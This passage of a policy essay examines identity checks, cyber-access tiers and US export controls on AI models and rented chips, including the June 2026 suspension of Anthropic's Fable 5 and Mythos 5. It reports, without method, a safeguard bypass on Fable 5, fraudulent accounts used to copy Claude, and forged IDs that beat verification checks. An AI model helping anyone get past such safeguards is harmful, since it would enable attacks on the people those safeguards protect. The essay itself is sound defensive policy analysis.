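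Egan and Heim acknowledge that a cloud company would struggle to verify what a customer says it is doing. A customer could also split a project among several accounts or suppliers to stay under the threshold. They want cloud companies to share information to catch this, although US competition law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Since so few customers would cross the threshold, they think officials could investigate individual cases.

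None of this would have stopped the operator in the hospital case, who sent a few thousand requests to a model that someone else had trained. That many requests take a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train GPT-4. Egan and Heim deliberately excluded running models from their proposal, though they thought governments might regulate it later. Their scheme would do more against a hostile state that wanted to train its own powerful model on rented chips.

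### The American rule proposed in 2024

The US government's proposal grew out of the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020, in which hackers linked to Russia entered American government networks, partly by abusing Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The effort stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI revived it and added a concern about AI training.

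On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, published a proposed rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would require each American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider to have a customer identification programme that collects foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and identifies their beneficial owners. The rule would also cover foreign resellers, which buy computing power from American companies and sell it on. Otherwise, a hostile customer could avoid the checks by buying through a reseller.

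Providers would also have to report when they learned that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would give the expected computing power, the start and finish dates, and details of the model and the customer's security practices. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commerce Secretary would decide later how large a model had to be to require a report. The government could also impose "special measures" that would force a provider to close or refuse accounts for individual customers or for customers in countries with a history of sponsoring cyberattacks.

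The proposal defines IaaS as computing resources on which the customer can run "software that is not predefined". A rented server fits this definition because the customer can install almost anything on it. People who send prompts to Claude or ChatGPT are using the provider's software, so a company that only sold access to a model would probably fall outside the rule. The definition is less clear for services that also let customers run their own code.

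The rule could still have helped C indirectly. A's operator connected through a rented server, and if an American company had supplied it, that company would have had to identify the renter. But the rule would have required these checks only for foreign customers, so an operator who passed as American would have avoided them.

Allison and Triolo point out that cloud companies do not normally know how customers test their models or whether hackers have broken into their systems, so the companies would have to depend on what customers tell them. They also note that both executive orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that gives the president broad powers in an emergency. Some legal scholars worried that overusing those powers would invite a court challenge, which could also endanger the American sanctions system.

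Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training. The customer identification requirement was based on Trump's own earlier order. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The entry summarises a copy from March 2025, but no final rule appears to have followed.

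California nearly adopted its own version in August 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. China's rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023 and cover AI-generated text, images and sound, already require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. Those rules are an awkward model for a democracy because they help the Chinese government control what people publish.

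Foreign governments had reservations about the American plan. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that such reporting could expose trade secrets and strengthen American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers could instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. This would suit C better because C could take part in the exchange, whereas under the American plan the reports would go to the US government, which would decide whom to cut off.

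### What AI companies check on their own

OpenAI introduced identity checks for some API customers in April 2025. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reports that an organisation had to supply a government-issued identity document to use certain future models, and that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The rules have since become stricter. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may also check a business's application against official registration or tax records and screen it for risk. Customers who fail verification can still use whatever was already available to them.

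Anthropic may ask customers to verify their identity when they want certain capabilities or as part of routine integrity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which go to Persona, a specialist company.

The most thorough checks apply to hacking ability. OpenAI's first access programme for security professionals, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), takes account of who is asking, because a prompt alone often does not reveal intent. Both companies now offer several levels of access. At each level the model refuses less security work:

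| Level of access | Who can apply | What it is for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as analysing malware | Identity and trust review |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Company approval, and a separate approval for the strongest model |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work | Identity or business verification |
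| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and tools for them | Proof of security work, background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems, such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |

These abilities are valuable enough to justify some trouble. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI offers it only to selected customers, whose API requests must by default come from approved networks. Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September.

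Some of these conditions would be a real obstacle to A's front company. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a small testing firm with no recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work for a client. Meeting these requirements would take a government much more effort than opening a new account with another card. It could do so with enough time and money, but it would have to prepare for months, and that work would be wasted if the firm were exposed.

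Even a perfect check on the applicant cannot stop an operator from using an access key stolen from a verified customer. Anthropic therefore requires members of the programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 members at the lowest level will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. Customers must also generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse after admitting them.

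Intermediaries also make identity checks harder. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledges that the company may see less of the user and the purpose when requests arrive through another company's platform. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to resell their access or build it into products for others. But a partner programme lets approved companies use the models in products they sell to clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic is more cautious. It approves some security services and restricted products, but does not yet accept applications for products that let the end customer prompt the model directly.

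The strict checks do not apply to most ordinary use. An applicant Anthropic rejects can still use its generally available models, which are good enough to write a deceptive email or sort stolen documents. A's operator might need nothing more. For ordinary accounts, providers rely more on basic restrictions such as OpenAI's list of supported countries. Such restrictions can be weak, as three Chinese laboratories showed when they used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude.

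These checks are also company policies, which each company can change. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, while OpenAI was opening its own cyber model to verified users more widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Both companies were responding to similar risks. If B relied on such voluntary checks to meet a duty to C, its compliance would depend on decisions it did not control.

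Involving a government would not necessarily protect C either. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. An electricity company in C that wanted this access to test its own grid would have to pass a review involving American officials, who have no obligation to put C's security first.

### What happened when banks had to check

The best test of whether businesses follow identity rules involved firms that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should identify a company's owners, since a company whose owner nobody can trace is useful for laundering money. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. They varied the supposed customer at random, so that some seemed harmless and others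 showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing.

In 48 percent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity document. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling a firm about the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Firms were much less likely to demand certified documents when the customer offered to pay extra to avoid the rules.

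The experiment measured what firms asked for by email, and some might have demanded documents later, before completing a sale. It also tested small firms that earn a fee for each company they register, whereas a large AI company has more to lose from a scandal and can automate its checks. But resellers of AI access look much more like the firms in the experiment, because they are numerous and earn money from each customer they accept. The results also matter for the AI company's own checks, because A's operator would use a front company with hidden owners to pass them.

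Registers of beneficial owners could help. Egan and Heim hoped that an American rule, due to start in January 2024, would help by making companies disclose who controlled them. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the government no longer collects that information from American front companies.

Enforcement also affects whether companies comply. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000, so customers split large sums into smaller ones until Congress made that a crime. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators of computing power should be willing to impose substantial fines from the beginning and reward employees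 who report violations.

Estimates suggest that these rules stop very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1 percent of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, put the effect of the whole policy at less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, according to an industry estimate that Egan and Heim cite.

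These figures probably make the rules look worse than they are. Seizure figures exclude money that criminals never tried to move through a bank, and nobody knows how much that is. Bank records also help the police solve crimes even when no money is recovered. Still, after decades of effort, banks have failed to keep out large numbers of determined criminals, most of whom had no government backing.

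An AI company may learn more about a customer's purpose from a long series of prompts than a bank can from a payment. The company can also close an account without proving a crime. But banks can draw on international institutions that AI companies lack. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fall short of them. A network of 166 national financial intelligence units exchanges information about suspects. No comparable system exists today to warn AI providers in other countries when one of B's AI companies rejects a front company.

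### Stolen licences and locked-out users

Identity checks create collections of documents that are worth stealing. On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The journalist Brian Krebs found the licences of nine friends and relatives in the collection, and all nine people had travelled on or near the dates attached to their scans. Several had shown their licences when renting a car. The evidence pointed to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries. The sellers said they had been copying new records for more than a year.

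The collection included licences of senior military and intelligence officials, according to *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026). It could also expose people hiding from violent partners, or witnesses living under new names. Members of Congress warned that foreign adversaries could increasingly infer Americans' behaviour from commercial data linked to such documents. Identity checks meant to keep hostile states out of AI services could therefore supply those states with intelligence.

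The theft also weakens the checks themselves, because impostors can use real people's details. They can also use forged documents. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, announced the seizure of websites belonging to VerifTools, which sold counterfeit passports and licences that could get past online identity checks. Live selfies and checks against official records make both kinds of fraud harder, but they require companies to collect still more personal data.

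IDScan's failure does not show that Persona, which checks Claude's users, is insecure. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and may use them only for verification and fraud prevention, and that Anthropic does not train its models on them. This gives users some protection, because a thief who breaks into Anthropic will not find the images there. But IDScan was also a specialist that held documents for other businesses. Smalley reports that Krebs has since found more than two dozen verification companies that store scans, often by default, and that their business customers often have to pay extra to prevent it.

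Deleting each scan after checking it would fit the lawmakers' advice to limit collection and storage, but investigators would lose some of the evidence that makes identity checks useful after an attack. As a compromise, companies could delete the scan but keep the customer's name and the result of the check.

Identity checks also exclude some honest people. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries it supports, and neither it nor Anthropic accepts digital identity cards. A person whose document the software misreads may have no remedy. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reported being locked out over a language mismatch and learned that the system did not allow a second attempt. One complaint does not show how often this happens, but a British government review also found shortcomings in identity companies' alternatives to biometric checks and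 in how they test their systems on different groups of people, according to McConvey (2026), in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*. Exiles from State A may also stay away because a leak would reveal to A's government which services they use.

Supporters of identity checks have a good reply when the alternative is a closed list of customers. OpenAI argues that verification lets it offer security tools to thousands of individual defenders by clear criteria, without deciding arbitrarily who deserves them. A small hospital's security team may have a better chance of passing verification than of being one of 40 organisations a company selects. Egan and Heim's reply about privacy is also sound for their own scheme, because the scheme would affect few customers and rely on billing data.

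Neither reply would justify checking everyone who uses an ordinary model. Such a rule would require documents from every student and office worker to find a few state-backed operators. Most people it flagged would be innocent, because honest users would vastly outnumber the operators, and an operator with a genuine passport from State A might still pass.

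## Is using a model from abroad an export?

Identity checks show a company who its customer is, and export controls let the host state forbid the company to serve that customer without a licence. But these controls apply only to exports, and a customer who uses a hosted model from abroad never receives the model. For years American officials did not treat remote use of software as an export. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did treat remote use of two Anthropic models as an export, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

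### Items, exports and releases

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern American exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The regulations apply to "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. In the regulations, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the drawings for a jet engine part.

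Sending or taking an item out of the United States, physically or electronically, is an export. A company can also export technology without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the engineer has "released" the technology to a foreign person. US law treats this release, known as a "deemed export", as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company not incorporated in the United States.

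A release has to reveal something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) first applied export rules to cloud computing when a company asked about customers who run programs on its computers over the internet. The bureau replied that supplying computing power is a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. If the user then exports the results, the provider is not the exporter. The provider also did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

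The opinion does not exempt controlled software or unpublished manuals that the provider sends to customers, which are exports. An American provider also needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly assist a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere in the world, and "knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable. An AI company that found a customer using its model to design a nerve agent could not lawfully keep serving that customer without a licence, whether or not the model's answers were exports. This rule would not cover the attack on State C's hospitals, which involved no chemical or biological weapon.

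According to DeButts (2014), BIS decided in 2011 that a provider does not export customers' data to foreign employees by letting them maintain its servers. Giving them other controlled software or technology could still require a licence. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the first two opinions covered only a limited range of situations.

The third opinion addresses the case closest to hosted AI. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. It found no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". DeButts described the three opinions as an effective safe harbour for cloud companies, but BIS's remark means that the safe harbour may not cover exports of technology.

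In the 2014 example, the customer sent in data and got the same data back in processed form. State A's operator may get back an explanation or code that it did not have before. The company that asked for the 2009 opinion also said it could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI company usually can. The opinions are therefore good authority that using a model does not export the model, but they do not settle whether a model's answer can export technology.

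### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination. BIS reasoned that outsiders can often find a model's basic design in published work or reconstruct it, but that training new weights may be much harder.

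The rule would have applied if an American company had copied its weights to a data centre in the Emirates, but not if A's operator had used a hosted model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind it until November 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on chips and rented computing power. The bureau had never enforced the control on weights.

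### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

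On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. BIS can use this kind of letter to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

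Lutnick's letter was much broader. He required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

He relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told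 Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim control power before, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). That night, Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

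After two weeks of meetings, Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to certain American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and to their foreign employees. An annex listed the organisations. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained unavailable and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

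On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day with a new automated filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models and to report serious bypasses quickly.

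### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

While the order was in force, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had of a risk from military intelligence, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had judged those models by the same standard. They also pointed out that the 2018 act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether it had done this.

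Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that no interagency review had taken place and that Kessler did not think one was required, because is-informed letters do not follow the same process as licence applications. That may be right for section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could skip the separate procedure for emerging technologies. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a reported phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, did the assessment work.

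Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court has decided whether the letter was lawful.

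### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government had reason to worry, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities through Fable 5. If one team had found a way past them within days, officials could not know what a foreign intelligence service might find. A suspension is also reversible, unlike a break-in.

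David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his account that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an unnamed official who called the controls "a last resort" after hours of talks.

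Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a small number of minor flaws, all already known. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic argued that no leading company could release a model if a single narrow bypass were enough to recall it. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

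Anthropic later reported that older and weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. If those results are right, shutting off Fable 5 did not deny Chinese military intelligence anything that the bypass had revealed. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the government has not published a competing assessment.

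The bypass may not have been the only reason. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a more serious concern, and a better filter on Fable 5 would not resolve it. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The administration has not publicly said which of these concerns it had resolved by 30 June.

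### Does an answer release the model?

Even if foreign access to a model were dangerous, that alone would not make it an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the model.

Weights fit the law best because running the model requires them. But a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

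Lutnick's letter applied to any use. Arguing the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless says that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. This answers the objection that the controls cover only physical goods, but it does not show that the customer receives the technology, since a user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

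The government's best argument is that giving a customer access to a model amounts to a transfer if the customer can use that access to reproduce the technology. Chinese laboratories have already used distillation to copy some of Claude's abilities.

Harvard Law Review compares distilling a model with reverse-engineering object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually deliver programs. With much effort, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR's deemed export rule covers source code but not object code. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

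The comparison is persuasive for foreign users inside the United States. It is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export of software. For them, the better argument is the one BIS gave in 2014, that the customer never receives a copy. Distillation produces a different model with its own weights rather than a copy, and only after thousands or millions of exchanges. Distillation might justify a control on customers who collect answers in bulk, but hardly one on a Canadian lawyer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

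Congress may also have assumed that BIS lacked this power, since in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access.

### Could the answer itself be the export?

Rozenshtein's remaining possibility is that an answer is itself technology if it contains information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, because the company plainly sends the answer to the user. The 2014 opinion's remark about exports of technology does not rule this out.

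This is the most convincing basis for a control, and it fits the hospital case. If the model wrote a tool for A's operator to break into networks, the company may have exported something that the EAR covers, even though the model never left B. The EAR would not cover an email written in State C's language.

It is a poor defence of the letter Lutnick sent. He named two whole models and did not identify particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help to develop. Harvard Law Review adds that a ban on all use restricts answers that do not yet exist, which looks like a control on potential access. A control on answers would instead require the company to screen what the model produces. Anthropic's safeguards already did this, so the dispute would be about how well they worked.

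Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 fell under the EAR's exemption for software that is already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible. But it fits badly with the argument that customers never receive the model, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none of them had a copy.

### From military intelligence to every foreigner

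Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick used it to impose a worldwide requirement that also restricted civilians, such as nurses in Norway and programmers in Brazil. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

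The government could reply that a rule limited to users in China would have missed operators who appeared to be elsewhere. This is a fair point about evasion, but the same argument would apply to every sale, because any buyer of any product might be a front for Chinese intelligence. If that possibility were enough, the list of countries in section 744.22 would have no purpose.

Sanctions law might have been an alternative, since the US Treasury already uses its emergency powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia without having to call them exports. But the emergency powers act protects "informational materials", and Legion argued that the models and their answers qualify. The government therefore had a weak legal case for banning all foreign use and a stronger one for controlling weights or particular answers.

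### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Lutnick's order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Billing and network addresses do not establish nationality, since a Canadian citizen may live in Texas. Cloud companies had little reason to collect this information because BIS had told them in 2009 that they did not need it.

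To apply Lutnick's rule exactly, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every person behind every request. Asking each account holder for a passport would not have been enough, because the account holder is often a company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model through an internal tool or an automated agent without choosing it or knowing it was there. During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect nationality data, but the change did not itself provide that data.

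A service that cannot tell which users a rule covers must block everyone or risk penalties. The narrower the rule, the more the service must know about its users to avoid blocking people the rule does not cover.

The 26 June exemptions show a more practical approach. Lutnick stopped sorting users by nationality and approved named organisations, along with their foreign employees. Anthropic could identify an organisation's account. Commerce normally uses these letters against named customers, whose accounts Anthropic could also close. If C warned B about a front company, an order naming that company would block its access without affecting anyone else. A nationality rule might miss the company if it were registered in B.

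The approved list still served American priorities. It left out the allies whose cyber defences, as Axios notes, the shutdown had weakened.

### Since June, and in Europe

The United States does not appear to have adopted a general rule on access to models since then. The November 2026 rule concerns chips and rented computing power. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. In late June, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export control order.

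European law depends more on where the recipient is. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items, an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a place outside the EU, or making it available electronically to people there. The regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed export, so a European version of Lutnick's order would not automatically have covered foreign employees in Paris.

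"Making available" sounds broader than "release", but it is unclear whether the term covers letting a customer use a program without obtaining a copy. The regulation also restricts technical assistance connected with listed items, including advice given electronically, when the assistance is intended for certain weapons or military uses. An AI model's answer resembles such advice, although the drafters probably had human consultants in mind.

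A rule based on location is easier to apply than one based on nationality because a provider can see a user's network address but not their passport. It is also easier to evade, since A's operator could rent a server in Frankfurt and appear to be in Germany.

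## Can export controls reach rented computing power?

A customer who rents an AI chip over the internet never receives it, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department narrowed this gap by controlling shipments of chips to data centres that serve such customers. The rule applies only to large amounts of computing power, so it would not affect State A's operator, who needs only a few thousand answers from a model that someone else runs.

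### Why companies could rent what they could not buy

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries, called Country Group D:5 in the export regulations, number more than 20 and include China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule applies wherever the buyer itself is, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. A Chinese company could not avoid it by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary.

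But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully. BIS had said in 2009 that supplying computing power is not an export. American controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers who would have needed a licence to receive the chips, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

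Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, rents Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips into China, which would have been illegal without a licence.

### A bill that would cover all remote access

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as it already controls exports. *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item under American jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine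 that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

In the debate, members talked mostly about Chinese companies renting chips. One supporter, Baumgartner of Washington State, said the definition covered people from a few countries of concern, such as China and Russia, but the text covers any foreign person. It can include software as well as chips, and the item does not have to be abroad. Commerce could probably use it to require licences for foreign use of a model hosted in Virginia, which would give the department a much firmer basis for an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

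The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill, since in mid-November ABC News reported only that it had passed the House. Senators were considering other measures, including one to make the Commerce Department track AI chips and another to make allies such as Japan and the Netherlands match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

### Chinese buyers as gatekeepers

Three days after the House debate, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some chips easier to sell to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences to send these chips to China, but now decides case by case. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's sales for use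 in the United States.

Other conditions concern renting. The Chinese buyer must run know-your-customer checks to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, and must limit the computing services it offers. The exporter's application must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

This makes a Chinese data centre responsible for keeping Chinese military users off its machines. The Chinese government may want those users to have access, and it has far more power over the data centre than BIS does. BIS says it will routinely confirm what applicants certify, but it would depend on a list of remote users that the business earning money from them helped compile.

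The January rule was also, oddly, stricter on some subsidiaries than on their parent companies. A Chinese company that wanted H200s in Shanghai got a case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal.

### What the November rule requires

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. The requirement applies if the person doing so knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. The rule does not ban renting that computing power. The chip or server supplier will usually apply for the licence, and the Chinese customer does not have to apply for anything.

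American law applies to sales of covered chips between two foreign companies because the chips remain subject to it after they leave the United States. It also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Foreign products with only a little American content are usually exempt, but that exemption does not apply to these chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Putting a covered chip in a foreign-made server therefore does not exempt it.

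The rule can also apply long after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 chips for local customers and a year later wants to rent half of them to a laboratory in Beijing. The company would need a licence even though the chips stay where they are, because their use has changed. BIS will consider each application on its merits, so a Chinese subsidiary abroad may still find it easier to rent chips than to buy them.

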